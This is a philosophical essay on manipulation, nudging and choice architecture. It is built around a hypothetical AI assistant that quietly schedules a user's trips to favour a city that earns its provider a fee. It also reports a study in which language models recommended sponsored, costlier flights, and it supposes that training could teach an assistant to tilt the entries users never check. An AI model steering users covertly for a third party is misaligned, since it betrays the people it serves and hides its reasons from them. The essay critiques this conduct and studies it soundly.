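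Susser (2019), in *Invisible Influence*, argues that digital technology makes this kind of influence much easier. He imagines a cafeteria rearranged for each person who walks in. This would be hard to do with real shelves, but websites and apps routinely do the equivalent, using what they have recorded about each user. Susser calls the result an *adaptive choice architecture*. Drawing on the philosophy of technology, he adds that people who are used to a tool stop noticing it and attend to what they are doing with it, as a carpenter looks at the nail and not at the hammer. He concludes that people are deeply susceptible to manipulation by arrangements fitted to them individually, because these reach them through technology they have stopped noticing.

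The argument supports only half of the definition. A person who wears glasses seldom notices them, but she can become aware of them whenever she likes. Similarly, Ana may not think about who drew up her calendar, but she can open it and look. To show that the influence is fully hidden, Susser also needs to explain why looking wouldn't help her much. One reason may be that the arrangement is fitted to her personally. Customers in an ordinary cafeteria all see the same counter, and a regular may notice that the cakes have moved. Ana sees only her own calendar, so she can't compare it with another user's or with the one the assistant would have planned if no one had been paying a fee.

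Susser's examples are less clear-cut than Ana's month. When a user had walked less than usual, the fitness-tracker app Garmin Connect showed a graph of the drop beside ten healthy work habits, one of which was an advertisement for a $40 sleep programme. Presenting an advertisement as health advice is close to plain deception. In Susser's other example, Uber had shown its drivers a coloured map of high-demand areas with the exact extra pay in each. In October 2015 it kept the colours and removed the figures. Susser thinks Uber was exploiting a habit it had taught its drivers. That is plausible, but any driver could see that the figures were gone.

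Open pressure is a more serious problem for the definition. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father thinks she should save the money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels guilty and cancels. Even if Janice knows exactly what her father is doing and how it works, most people would still call it manipulation. The same goes for nagging, which would hardly work if nobody noticed it. Situational manipulation can be just as open. The camping trip happens in front of you, and Smith announced the water tower in advance. Noggle adds that a party that redraws electoral districts in its own favour still seems to be manipulating even when it does so openly.

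Some philosophers reply that the influence can be open as long as the intention behind it is hidden. This doesn't explain how a teenager who nags for a phone can be manipulative, since everybody in the house knows what the teenager wants. Gregory Whitfield counts changing the structure within which someone acts as one of the central types of manipulation. He requires only that the manipulator's methods let him plausibly deny his intentions. The teenager can't plausibly deny them either, yet the nagging still seems manipulative.

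These cases still allow a more modest claim. Strudler called his description "sufficient even though not exhaustive", and on that reading hidden influence is one of several ways to manipulate somebody. This would cover the hotel list and the arranged month, but nagging and the camping trip would need another explanation, so the claim wouldn't identify what all manipulation has in common. Even the modest claim may be too broad, since people constantly influence each other in unnoticed ways and often mean well.

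### The dinner host

Suppose a woman hosting a dinner invites two friends who she thinks would like each other, seats them side by side, puts a guest who might bore them at the far end, and opens the wine early. She has arranged other people's circumstances to get them to behave as she wants, and she hasn't told them. If that is enough to count as manipulation, every competent host is a manipulator, and so is every teacher who separates two students who chat in class.

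One reply adds a condition from Robert Goodin, whose 1980 book treats manipulation as a deceptive use of power. He required that manipulation go against the target's *putative will*, roughly what she would have chosen without it. The guests came hoping for good company, so the host has not gone against their will. But the condition is hard to apply to someone who hasn't made up her mind. Ana began the month undecided, and perhaps nobody can say which city she would otherwise have picked.

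Cohen describes a case that makes the condition seem doubtful. Gabby is indifferent between two options, A and D, and Daphne gains if Gabby picks D. Daphne first persuades her to take B. Once Gabby is used to B, Daphne uses a few sound arguments to move her to C, and later to D. Gabby never reasons badly, and she ends up with an option she didn't object to and might well have chosen anyway. Cohen still thinks Daphne has manipulated her, by making her a pawn in a plan she knew nothing about.

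People's expectations of one another seem a better guide. Cohen points out that we don't normally call it manipulation to smile at a clerk or dress well for a job interview, though both are meant to influence someone by means other than reasons. Both are normal behaviour, and the clerk and the interviewer know that people do these things. Dinner guests likewise know that hosts think about seating. But if a host seats a guest next to an insurance salesman who pays the host for every introduction, the guest would be right to feel used, even though the chairs and the wine are the same. Ana is in much the same position. She expects the assistant to consider fares, meetings and sleep when it arranges her month, but not to arrange the month to favour one city.

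Alternatively, one can accept that the host is a manipulator and deny that this matters. Cohen goes some way toward this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts many of the small tactics that ease awkwardness between people as manipulation and thinks social life depends on them. Someone who holds this view cannot object to the arranged month merely by calling it manipulation.

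### Where the situation ends and the mind begins

The other common objection is that nobody has drawn a clear line between arranging a person's situation and working on her mind. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Irving might threaten to end his friendship with Tonya unless she does what he wants. This is emotional blackmail, and it looks like an attack on her feelings. But Tonya can also no longer do as she prefers and keep her friend, so by Mills's test of outer and inner changes, Irving has altered her situation. Iago's handkerchief seems to work on Othello's mind instead, because it gives him a false suspicion. Yet Irving's threat surely interferes with someone's mind at least as directly as a dropped handkerchief does.

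This unclarity is a bigger problem for people who limit manipulation to influence on the mind, because their verdicts depend on where the line falls. People who think arranging the situation can also be manipulation need the line only to sort cases. Still, the malingerer does seem to have done different things to the policeman and the psychiatrist, and a good theory should explain the difference. According to the encyclopedia, much of this work remains to be done.

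Barnhill proposes distinguishing manipulation of a person from manipulation of a situation by the target's response instead of the manipulator's method. If someone makes you respond badly, he has manipulated *you*, whether he did it with words or by baking cookies before you viewed his house. If he changes things so that the response he wants becomes the right one, as with the camping trip, he has manipulated your *situation*. The handkerchief case then counts as manipulating a person, since Othello responds terribly. Irving's threat could be either, depending on whether his friendship is worth what he is asking for it.

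On this proposal, whether the provider manipulated Ana by arranging her month depends on how she responds. It has manipulated her if her tiredness affects her view of Oslo, but it has manipulated only her situation if she allows for the tiredness. The calendar is the same in both cases, and the product manager who wrote the rule couldn't have known which would happen. It would be odd to judge him more leniently because Ana turned out to be a careful thinker.

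### Manipulation by degrees

Cohen thinks that direct and indirect manipulation blend into each other, and that it is a mistake to look for a strict definition. He treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*, like *game*. Games resemble one another in many ways, but it is hard to find one feature they all share. Cohen lists ten criteria for manipulation, none of which is necessary. They are the kind of intention behind the influence, how strong that intention is, getting into the target's head, exploiting a psychological vulnerability, bypassing or subverting rational control, lack of transparency, the effect on the target, whether the influence serves the influencer, making the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how little influence people would normally expect in the circumstances. The more criteria a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

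The arranged month meets most of these criteria if the product manager planned it. He means to steer Ana, the plan makes use of how she copes with night flights, she doesn't know the plan exists or what it is for, and the provider collects the fee. Rational control is the criterion it meets least clearly, because Ana, if she is careful, thinks clearly throughout. If nobody planned the month, it may not meet the two criteria about intention either, though Michael Klenk would ask only whether someone had been careless about how the influence works. The open refusal also serves the provider, but Ana can see it, and it requires no insight into her. The dinner host has a plan and keeps quiet about it, but her guests expect something of the kind and she exploits nobody's weakness.

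This answers both objections fairly well. The host and the provider can fall at different points on one scale, so a critic of the arranged month doesn't have to condemn seating plans. The blurred line between situation and mind also matters less, because acting on someone's mind is now one of ten considerations and can itself be a matter of degree.

This definition is so flexible that it is difficult to refute, which is both a strength and a weakness. Felicia Ackerman proposed a similar view in 1995, and Barnhill joked in her workshop draft that she would fall back on it once her audience had produced seventeen counterexamples to her own definition. Counting criteria may also fail to settle real disagreements. Cohen holds that we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, and that this perception determines which combinations of criteria qualify. The product manager may look at Ana's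 calendar and see an efficient month with a cheap fare to Oslo, while Ana sees a trap once she hears about the fee.

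## The view that arranging choices is unavoidable and often acceptable

If Ana complained about her month, the product manager could answer that the Oslo trip had to go in some week. She asked for a plan, and any plan puts the trips on particular days and in some order. Defenders of choice architecture make much the same argument in general, and they have a point. An assistant that listed every flight to Oslo in random order, with three-stop itineraries mixed in with the direct ones, would be useless.

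Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defend this view in their 2008 book *Nudge*. Their example is Carolyn, who directs food services for a large school system and has noticed that students tend to take the food that catches their eye. She could arrange the food to make money, at random, to promote what she thinks is best for the students, or to promote what they would think best for themselves. Thaler and Sunstein favour the last option. Ivanković and Moles (2025) explain in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view* that a nudge in the original sense must be cheap and easy to avoid and must leave people better off by their own judgment.

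The second condition makes nudging a form of *means paternalism*, which interferes with how a person pursues her goals but leaves the goals to her. Suppose an employee wants to save for retirement but never fills in the form. If her employer enrols her automatically and lets her leave whenever she likes, she gets what she wanted, and a colleague who doesn't want a pension spends a few minutes opting out. An assistant could help Ana in many similar ways, such as dropping the flights with two changes, keeping both trips out of the week when her employer closes its accounts, and reminding her when an answer is due.

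### The inevitability argument

Thaler and Sunstein called many objections to nudging as such "a literal nonstarter", because every setting in which people choose will influence them somehow.

1. However someone presents or schedules a set of options, the arrangement will influence what people choose.
2. Someone has to present or schedule the options in some way.
3. So nobody in that position can avoid influencing people's choices.
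4. If people can't avoid exerting an influence, they do no wrong by choosing its direction on purpose.
5. The best direction is the one that leaves the choosers better off by their own lights.
6. So it is permissible, and often good, to arrange people's choices on purpose.

*Situationism, Manipulation, and Objective Self-Awareness* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from classical Confucian ethics. It argues that we cannot avoid influencing one another, so the only question is how to do it.

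The first three steps are hard to dispute, but they establish less than they seem to. Ivanković and Moles point out that influence may be inevitable while paternalism is not, since Carolyn could choose to maximise profits. Nudging isn't inevitable either, because she could move the desserts so far away that students couldn't easily get them. Similarly, every plan will affect Ana, but a plan needn't favour one city. The assistant could give Lisbon and Oslo a long weekend each, with a friend in each city. One trip would still come first, which might matter a little, but much less than a dawn arrival in the worst week of the month.

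Most of the dispute is about step 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers it with an example. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but this doesn't excuse the bump that Jones chose. The encyclopedia cites Massimo Renzo and Thomas Douglas for similar arguments.

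A defender of nudging could argue that the bump is wrong because of what it does to the rival. If Jones has to lean on somebody when the train brakes, and he leans on a tall man with a firm grip instead of on a child, he has chosen the direction of an unavoidable bump, but nobody would object. This seems right, and it is compatible with the encyclopedia's conclusion, which is only that inevitability does not *by itself* make deliberate influence legitimate. The purpose of the influence also matters. The arranged month resembles the bump that put the rival on the platform, because the assistant used the need for some schedule to eliminate Oslo as an option.

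Sunstein (2025), in *Defining Manipulation*, doesn't treat the inevitability of design as a complete excuse. He considers a supermarket that puts sweets at the checkout and high-profit goods at eye level solely to raise revenue. He grants that every store must have some design, but still thinks it fair to call this one manipulative.

### Carolyn, Bill and James

Critics of step 4 usually distinguish accident from design. They say a badly placed shelf may influence a customer without anyone steering him. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch wrote that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another", even when chance would have influenced people just as strongly.

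Ivanković and Moles think this distinction loses most of its importance once the person in charge can predict what every layout will do. In their version, Carolyn manages a single cafeteria, and a customer who has read about nudging accuses her of manipulating him. She replies that she knows roughly how any layout would steer her customers, including the one she would get by doing nothing, so she can't avoid choosing with those effects in mind. The customer would have a fair complaint against Naïve Bill, who has studied nudging for a week and knows the effect of only one trick, because Bill could have chosen not to use it.

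Carolyn then loses her job because of a protest. Her replacements, who lack her expertise, happen to put the food back almost exactly as she had it. They are followed by James, who is as expert as Carolyn. He sees what the layout will do and is happy to leave it in place. James has arranged nothing, yet it is hard to see why the customer should have a better complaint against Carolyn than against him. Ivanković and Moles conclude that what matters in such cases is what the layout promotes, and that it matters little whether anyone designed it.

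This argument gives Ana's provider an answer to the complaint that the assistant arranged her month at all. But it weakens the provider's excuse about the cheap fare, because Ivanković and Moles hold experts accountable for the effects they foresee as well as those they intend. If the provider could predict that a night flight in the accounts week would put Ana off Oslo, it is accountable for that, whatever the fare was.

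The argument also has the uncomfortable consequence that the more an assistant's provider learns about Ana, the less she can object to being steered. Carolyn can predict what crowds will do, but not what the angry customer will eat, because she would have to know his tastes and values intimately. An assistant that has read Ana's mail for years comes much closer to knowing hers, so the inevitability argument applies to it with more force than to any cafeteria. It would be strange if a company could move from Bill's position to Carolyn's by collecting more data. Ivanković and Moles can reply that Ana can still object to the direction in which it steers her. That is true, but someone might reasonably mind being so predictable to a company even when it steers her well.

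The provider might try to avoid the problem by leaving the layout to chance. The political theorist T. M. Wilkinson has suggested that a random layout puts nobody under anyone else's control. Ivanković and Moles answer that it is hard to imagine a randomly laid out park or a doctor who randomises how he explains a diagnosis, and that anyone who vetoes the harmful random layouts is arranging choices again. Ana's trips are easier to randomise, since the assistant could toss a coin to decide which city gets the accounts week. This would be fair to the two employers, but it wouldn't help Ana, who would still be exhausted when she saw one of the cities. Her case supports what defenders of nudging have long said, that people need a good arrangement more than a neutral one.

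### The salad and the spray

A defence closely related to the inevitability argument is that a nudge is innocent because it only replaces one influence with another of the same kind. Some food has to be at eye level, for example, and the nudge puts salad there. Douglas tests this idea in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* with the case of a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving customers a mild desire for flavours that vegetables usually have. Many philosophers would say that the spray wrongs customers who haven't agreed to it. Yet body chemistry, such as low blood sugar, already affects what people want for lunch, so the spray also replaces one influence with another of the same kind.

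Putting the salad at eye level, like using the spray, replaces an accidental influence with a deliberate one and pushes people towards different food, so neither feature distinguishes the spray from a typical nudge. Douglas therefore thinks that if the defence shows typical nudges to be harmless, it shows the same about the spray. Ana's night flight falls between a typical nudge and the spray, because it is a calendar entry but affects her through lack of sleep. She would have been tired on some days of the month anyway, and under the defence the provider could choose which days.

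### Conditions for an acceptable nudge

Most defenders of nudging add conditions to the argument that arranging choices is unavoidable. Sunstein says that officials who choose a default, the option people get if they do nothing, do not manipulate anyone as long as they hide nothing and make it easy to opt out. He adds in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) that an ethical objection is less likely to convince when the ends are legitimate and the nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. Together with Thaler and Sunstein's original definition, these conditions give three tests: whether people can easily resist the nudge, whether they can see it, and whether it serves their own ends.

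The arranged month seems to pass the test of resistance, because Ana can move the Oslo trip with one message. Sunstein observes that people reject defaults they genuinely dislike. But Ana would have to know before travelling that she would dislike the week, and she finds out what it did to her only afterwards, if at all. She also has limited attention. Ivanković and Moles imagine a student called Jeff whose cafeteria puts up posters about how the layout influences him. He reads them for several days, then stops noticing them when his exams come. Ana has more to watch than Jeff's one counter, because her assistant arranges her travel, mail and evenings. Checking every entry for a hidden motive could take her as much effort as doing the planning herself.

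Training could make the problem worse if it rewards the assistant for plans that end in a fee and reduces its reward when Ana makes corrections. The assistant may then learn to favour Lisbon mainly in the entries she never corrects. She could still change any entry easily, but she would leave the ones that steer her towards Lisbon as they are.

Ana's calendar only partly passes the test of openness, because she can see the whole calendar but not the reason for it. A cafeteria can pass with a notice saying that the salad is at eye level to improve people's health. The equivalent for Ana would be a note saying that the provider earns a fee if she moves to Lisbon and has therefore put Oslo in her busiest week. No provider would send that, and a vaguer note about "partners" would tell her little. De Marco and Douglas question a common argument that nudges should be transparent because transparency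 makes them easier to resist. Ana's case gives some reason to treat transparency and ease of resistance separately, because she would be just as tired if she knew why.

Public scrutiny is harder still. A journalist can photograph a cafeteria counter and parents can complain about it, but Ana's plan for the month goes only to her. If training produced the tilt, the provider may have no policy to publish, only a record that certain kinds of plans brought in more fees.

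Because of the fee, the month fails the test of serving Ana's own ends. But suppose there were no fee, and the assistant arranged the month so that she would pick Lisbon for her own good, having inferred from her mail that she is happiest near old friends. According to *Nudges and hard choices* (Raskoff 2022), proponents often claim that nudges respect autonomy because people make better choices while still choosing. That reasoning fits the employee with the pension, who already wanted to save. Ana, however, asked for the trips because she doesn't yet know what she wants. If she moves to Lisbon, she may say in two years that she chose well, but she might have said the same in Oslo, so her later satisfaction can't show that the assistant served a preference she already had.

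Ivanković and Moles note that Sunstein admits nudges can hardly avoid affecting people's ends as well as their means. This is a minor worry for cafeteria food but a major one for a choice of country. But Ana has one settled end, to find out about both cities, and an assistant could serve it by giving her two fair visits.

### Sludge and a right against manipulation

Companies can use the same knowledge of human behaviour to discourage people with needless effort, known as sludge. For example, a subscription may take one click to start but a long phone call to cancel, a design that Next Big Idea Club's *You're Being Manipulated* (2026) calls "easy in, hard out". Sludge can't be a nudge by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, because a nudge has to be easy to avoid.

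Assistants could free people from much sludge by waiting on hold and filling in forms for them. But an assistant that does this for only some options can produce the same effect as sludge without adding any obstacle. Before Ana had an assistant, booking a flight to either city took her twenty minutes. When the assistant openly refuses to book Oslo, Lisbon takes her no time and Oslo still takes twenty minutes. Oslo is no harder to book than before, but the gap between the cities is the same as if the provider had added a twenty-minute form to one of them.

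Sunstein, who helped popularize nudging, now also argues for a moral right not to be manipulated. *Manipulation As Theft* (2022) gives two grounds for it. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces a person's choice about their own life with the choice of an outsider who probably knows less about that life. The second ground is a little weaker if an assistant knows Ana very well, but that knowledge should not reassure her if the provider uses it to earn a fee.

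A *legal* right is more difficult because, as Sunstein (2025) warns in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, a general ban could be too vague and too broad. He suggests starting with the worst practices. He thinks some manipulators are thieves, such as those who hide terms or automatically enrol people in programmes that take their money and time. A law against these practices would stop the provider from signing Ana up for a paid relocation package without asking her, but it would probably not cover the arranged month, in which she pays for two trips she asked for. The moral right might extend further. On one of Sunstein's broader definitions, manipulation is influence that fails to respect a person's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. The arranged month plausibly fits this definition, because it gives Ana lopsided experience on which to base her decision.

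### How strong are nudges?

All of this matters less if nudges barely work. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 measured effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of d = 0.43. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a d of 0.43 means that a randomly chosen person who got the nudge has about a 62 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't, compared with 50 percent if the nudge had no effect.

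But studies with striking results are more likely to be published, which inflates the average effect. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that combines several models of this bias. The average fell to d = 0.04, with a 95 percent interval from 0.00 to 0.14, which lowers the 62 percent to 51. The data fitted a small average effect and no average effect about equally well, so the reanalysis does not prove that nudges do nothing, though its title may suggest that. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was above zero.

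The results also differed by type of nudge. Giving people information had an average effect of zero after the correction. For changes to the structure of a choice, such as a new default, the estimate was 0.12, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. An assistant that sets defaults and schedules is mostly changing the structure of choices, and the evidence on the effect of such changes is inconclusive.

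Another way to avoid the bias is to count every trial, published or not. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) assembled 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including all the trials run by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. In a comparison sample from academic journals, the average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points, from about 26 people in a hundred to 35. In the nudge units' trials, the effect was small but statistically clear, a rise of 1.4 points, from about 17.5 people in a hundred to 19. They attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples in the academic studies.

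Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of the effects of trying to make people behave in greener ways without paying them. After correction for bias, the average effect was zero, with strong evidence against any other average. Only eleven estimates concerned nudges in the narrow sense, and for those the result was uncertain. The overall finding also depended on the method, because an analysis using only one family of bias models was inconclusive about whether there was an effect.

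Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) disputes the near-zero averages. The models behind them assume that true effects form a symmetrical bell curve. If the centre is near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire, but 91 percent of the measured effects were positive. The models account for this by assuming that researchers left many negative results unpublished. The data could look the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and backfiring was rare. By the models' estimates, nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model.

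Those last figures are less impressive than they look. Whenever effects vary around zero, the positive ones have a positive average, which doesn't help an official who can't tell in advance which nudges those are. But an assistant might be able to find out by trying many arrangements on many users and keeping the ones that work. In one of the models, the standard deviation of true effects is about 0.3. If someone drew ten nudges at random from a bell curve with that spread, centred on zero, the best would have an expected effect of about 0.46. This is only an illustration, since the spread comes from studies of topics as different as portion sizes and household finance, and the effects of ten versions of one trip would probably vary much less.

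Averages can also hide differences between people. Imagine that seeing Lisbon first makes half of all users ten points more likely to choose it and the other half ten points less likely. A provider that always put Lisbon first would gain nothing on average. If its assistant could tell the two groups apart, it could make every user ten points more likely to choose Lisbon by showing it first only to the first group. If it guessed the group correctly only 70 percent of the time, the average gain would still be four points. We don't know whether people differ in such stable ways, and the variation among nudge studies can't settle this, because those studies also differ in what they tried and what they measured. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that an adaptive algorithm in an online game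 got players to pick one of two equally rewarded options about twice as often as the other.

There is also room for doubt on the other side, because moving country is a bigger step than taking a salad, and Ana will probably think about it for longer. None of these trials tested a month of small arrangements that all favour the same choice, so nobody knows whether the effects would add up or whether she would start to notice.

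However, the provider can profit even if the assistant has only a small influence on each user like Ana. *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2022) notes that the order of candidates on a ballot has a small but well-documented effect across whole populations. If a million users faced Ana's choice and the assistant had only the 1.4 percentage point effect that the nudge units achieved, 14,000 more of them would go to Lisbon, and the relocation firm would pay 14,000 more fees.

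## The view that what matters is power and loyalty

The assistant didn't change the other 986,000 users' choice of city, but they have a complaint too. They each let a company run a month of their lives, and the company ran it partly for a relocation firm. They can make that complaint without showing that the plan changed their minds or deciding whether to call it manipulation.

### Doing without a definition

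Barnhill had proposed a definition of manipulation herself, but in 2022 she argued that applied ethics often doesn't need one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her advice to find the feature of an influence that makes people call it manipulative, and then ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. In the arranged month, the feature might be the fee, the silence about it, the use of Ana's tiredness, or how much of her life one company arranges. People who disagree about the word can still discuss each of these, but her advice doesn't give a way to decide which ones are bad.

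In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023), Sophie Gibert rejects the Reasoning View, which holds that manipulation is wrong, when it is, because it impairs or gets around a person's practical reasoning. On her own Reductive View, there is no separate right against manipulation, so a manipulator does wrong only if he infringes some other right of the target's against interference. For example, he might wrong her by misleading her or by invading her privacy, and that infringement fully explains what was wrong with the manipulation.

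Her argument relies on cases in which someone makes another person's reasoning worse but, she thinks, does nothing wrong. Parmer (2024) collects several in *Manipulation in Work and Play*. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that their high prices make the sweaters and ties look cheap. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping he will take bad risks. A lawyer picks an expert witness partly because the witness is a charming family man.

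Parmer doubts these verdicts. Sports penalise some gamesmanship, and judges can exclude evidence likely to mislead a jury, which suggests that many people do object to such tactics. Where the tactics are acceptable, he thinks a convention may explain why. Boxing permits people to knock each other out, but nobody concludes from this that knocking people out is fine in general. He adds that people complain about being manipulated all the time. If Gibert is right, the complaint is always about something else, and she needs to explain why so many people misdescribe what happened to them.

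The boxing comparison works well for basketball, where both players know the game. It works less well for the suits, because many customers have never heard that a high first price affects how they judge the next one. But the customer knows that the saleswoman works for the shop. Suppose he had hired a personal shopper, who led him to the suits first because the shop was paying her a share of whatever he spent. He would see the same clothes in the same order, and his reasoning would suffer in the same way, but now he would have a serious grievance. This supports Gibert's claim that damage to reasoning can't be the whole explanation, and suggests that the rest lies in what the shopper owed him.

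### The kind master and the tutor

Another objection concerns the power itself. Philip Pettit defends a republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic rather than the American party. On this theory, a person is unfree if she is subject to *domination*, which means that someone else has the power to interfere in her choices at will, whether or not he uses it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. He never stops her from doing anything, but she acts only with his permission, which he could withdraw at any time.

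In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit counts fixing the agenda and rigging the consequences of people's actions as interference, alongside force and threats. The arranged month would be interference even if Ana reasoned perfectly. But domination would have begun earlier, when the provider became able to schedule the Oslo visit for any week it liked without anyone noticing. Ana would be just as subject to that power in a month when both visits were fair.

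Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that if the mere power to interfere made people unfree, too many people would count as unfree. Almost any strong man could knock down a stranger on an empty street, but we don't think he makes everyone he passes unfree. They hold that freedom depends on how *likely* interference is. A republican can answer that the strong man can't hit people at will, because the police would come after him. On this answer, it matters whether someone can interfere with impunity, and Ana's provider largely can. A cheap night flight in a busy week looks like ordinary planning, so the provider has little reason to fear that she will notice the interference.

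But Pettit doesn't object to all interference. He imagines someone who gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at a day's notice. When she asks for it that evening and he refuses, he is interfering, but on her terms, so he doesn't dominate her. Ana could likewise tell her assistant never to book her on a night flight, and it wouldn't dominate her by holding her to that. Logistical control becomes domination when she can't set the terms or take the control back. She can do both in principle, but she can't see the rule that favours Lisbon, and changing assistants would mean giving up one that has learned her habits over years.

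Jean-Jacques Rousseau recommended a similar kind of power in *Emile* (1762), his book on education. He wrote that "there is no subjection so complete as that which preserves the forms of freedom" (Barbara Foxley's translation). Emile's tutor seldom gives orders. He lets the boy do as he likes but arranges in advance what the boy will meet, so the tutor stays in control while Emile thinks he is the master.

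He also tells of a wilful boy in his care who insisted on going out alone. Rousseau arranged beforehand what would happen in the street, then let him go. Neighbours made remarks about the boy, other children teased him, and a friend of Rousseau's followed to keep him safe. The boy came home chastened and thought he had learned something about the world, which in a sense he had, though Rousseau had staged the experience.

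Rousseau thought that people resent another person's will but put up with the nature of things, so a tutor should make his will look like necessity. This reasoning applies uncomfortably well to Ana's calendar. When the assistant tells her that Oslo is in that week because the fare was lowest, a choice made for the provider's benefit looks like a fact about airlines. The comparison fails on consent, because Emile is a child and Rousseau had obtained the father's consent in the story of the street, whereas Ana is an adult and nobody else can consent for her.

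### Wanting what is within reach

Isaiah Berlin pointed out that if being free means being able to do what one wants, a prisoner could free himself by ceasing to want to leave. Jon Elster studied such changes in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls the result an *adaptive preference*. The fox hasn't tasted the grapes or thought it over. He stops wanting them because he can't get them, and he doesn't know that this is why.

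Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, and from learning. Someone who moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city may have learned what cities offer, in which case she should still prefer it after moving back. If she prefers the village again as soon as she returns, she was probably adapting to wherever she lived.

A month is too short for much of this to happen to Ana, but people may use the same assistant for many years. Ana's might easily handle some kinds of trip and openly refuse the kinds that earn the provider nothing. At first she would spend twenty minutes booking each of those herself. Later she would take them less often because they are a nuisance, and after five years she would say that she never much cared for them. None of the refusals would count as manipulation on most accounts that require a fault in her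 mind, but together they would have changed what she wants.

This is a conjecture about assistants, since Elster drew on a fable and on social history. If it is right, an assistant may serve its user badly even when it gives her what she wants. An assistant trained on Ana's recent choices would correctly follow her preferences by leaving out the trips she had given up, and she would say she was satisfied. Someone would notice the problem only by asking how she came to have those preferences.

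### What an agent owes

The personal shopper who takes a share from the shop has broken a *duty of loyalty*, which requires someone acting for another person to serve that person rather than herself or a third party. Lawyers owe it to clients and, in a broader ethical sense, doctors owe something like it to patients. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) apply it to AI assistants. They want the companies behind an assistant to act in the user's best interests within the task she has delegated, without undisclosed conflicts of interest. They argue that the software itself can't owe the duty because it is not a legal person and has no assets to pay for a breach.

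Unlike the other ideas about manipulation, the loyalty view does not require harm. Genasci Smith and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who trades shares using what she learns from a client. She has breached her duty even if the client loses nothing. The same reasoning explains why the 986,000 users have a complaint. Their assistant was working for someone else, even if they would have picked Lisbon anyway.

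This view also distinguishes the open refusal from the arranged month, which was hard to do by looking for a fault in Ana's reasoning. A lawyer may turn down a case, but she must not accept it and then handle it badly because the other side is paying her. An assistant that says it won't book Oslo has turned down part of the job, and Ana can give that part to someone else. In the arranged month, the assistant accepts the whole job and does half of it badly for a fee.

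Genasci Smith and colleagues consider disclosure, such as the provider telling Ana about the fee, valuable but insufficient. It helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to, and a user may never see the options that her assistant passed over.

Some doubt that the duty fits AI. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that the law treats a human agent and a client as a pair, whereas trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an AI agent does. There may therefore be no single party to hold the duty of loyalty. This is a problem when something goes wrong by accident, because each company can blame another. The problem is smaller in Ana's case, where the company that collects the fee also runs the assistant. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies say their systems are too complex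 for them to ensure that an agent acts in good faith for its user, that is a reason not to deploy it.

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) predicts that the first successful agents will be *platform agents*, which large technology companies control and which serve those companies' business interests. Such agents would give the companies more control over what people attend to and a larger cut of the transactions they handle. The paper's alternative is an *agent advocate*, which serves its user and has no competing obligations to a platform.

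### Whom do assistants serve?

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models as travel agents. A customer asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a cheaper one or one nearly twice as expensive from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The company used the *system prompt*, the instructions a model receives before the conversation begins, to suggest but not require that the model give priority to the sponsoring airlines. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias toward a brand wouldn't distort the result.

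Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28. On average, customers whose messages suggested a privileged background got the sponsored recommendation 64 percent of the time, while disadvantaged customers got it 49 percent of the time.

To find out what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the customer's wealth and the company's commission, and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

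*log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper fare − sponsored fare) ÷ wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare*

The log-odds rise as the recommendation becomes more likely. α is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to the customer's interests, and γ is its sensitivity to the company's income. If the fares are $300 and $600, the fraction after β is −0.3 for a customer with $1,000 and −0.003 for one with $100,000, so a positive β lowers the log-odds much more for the poorer customer.

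Most models responded to the customer's wealth. They responded less consistently to the commission, though some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that they had little room to do it more. This pattern doesn't look like determined loyalty to the company. Many models recommended the expensive flight by default once the company had suggested it. That is still bad for customers who could afford only the cheaper ticket, because the models recommended the expensive one to them 21 percent of the time on average.

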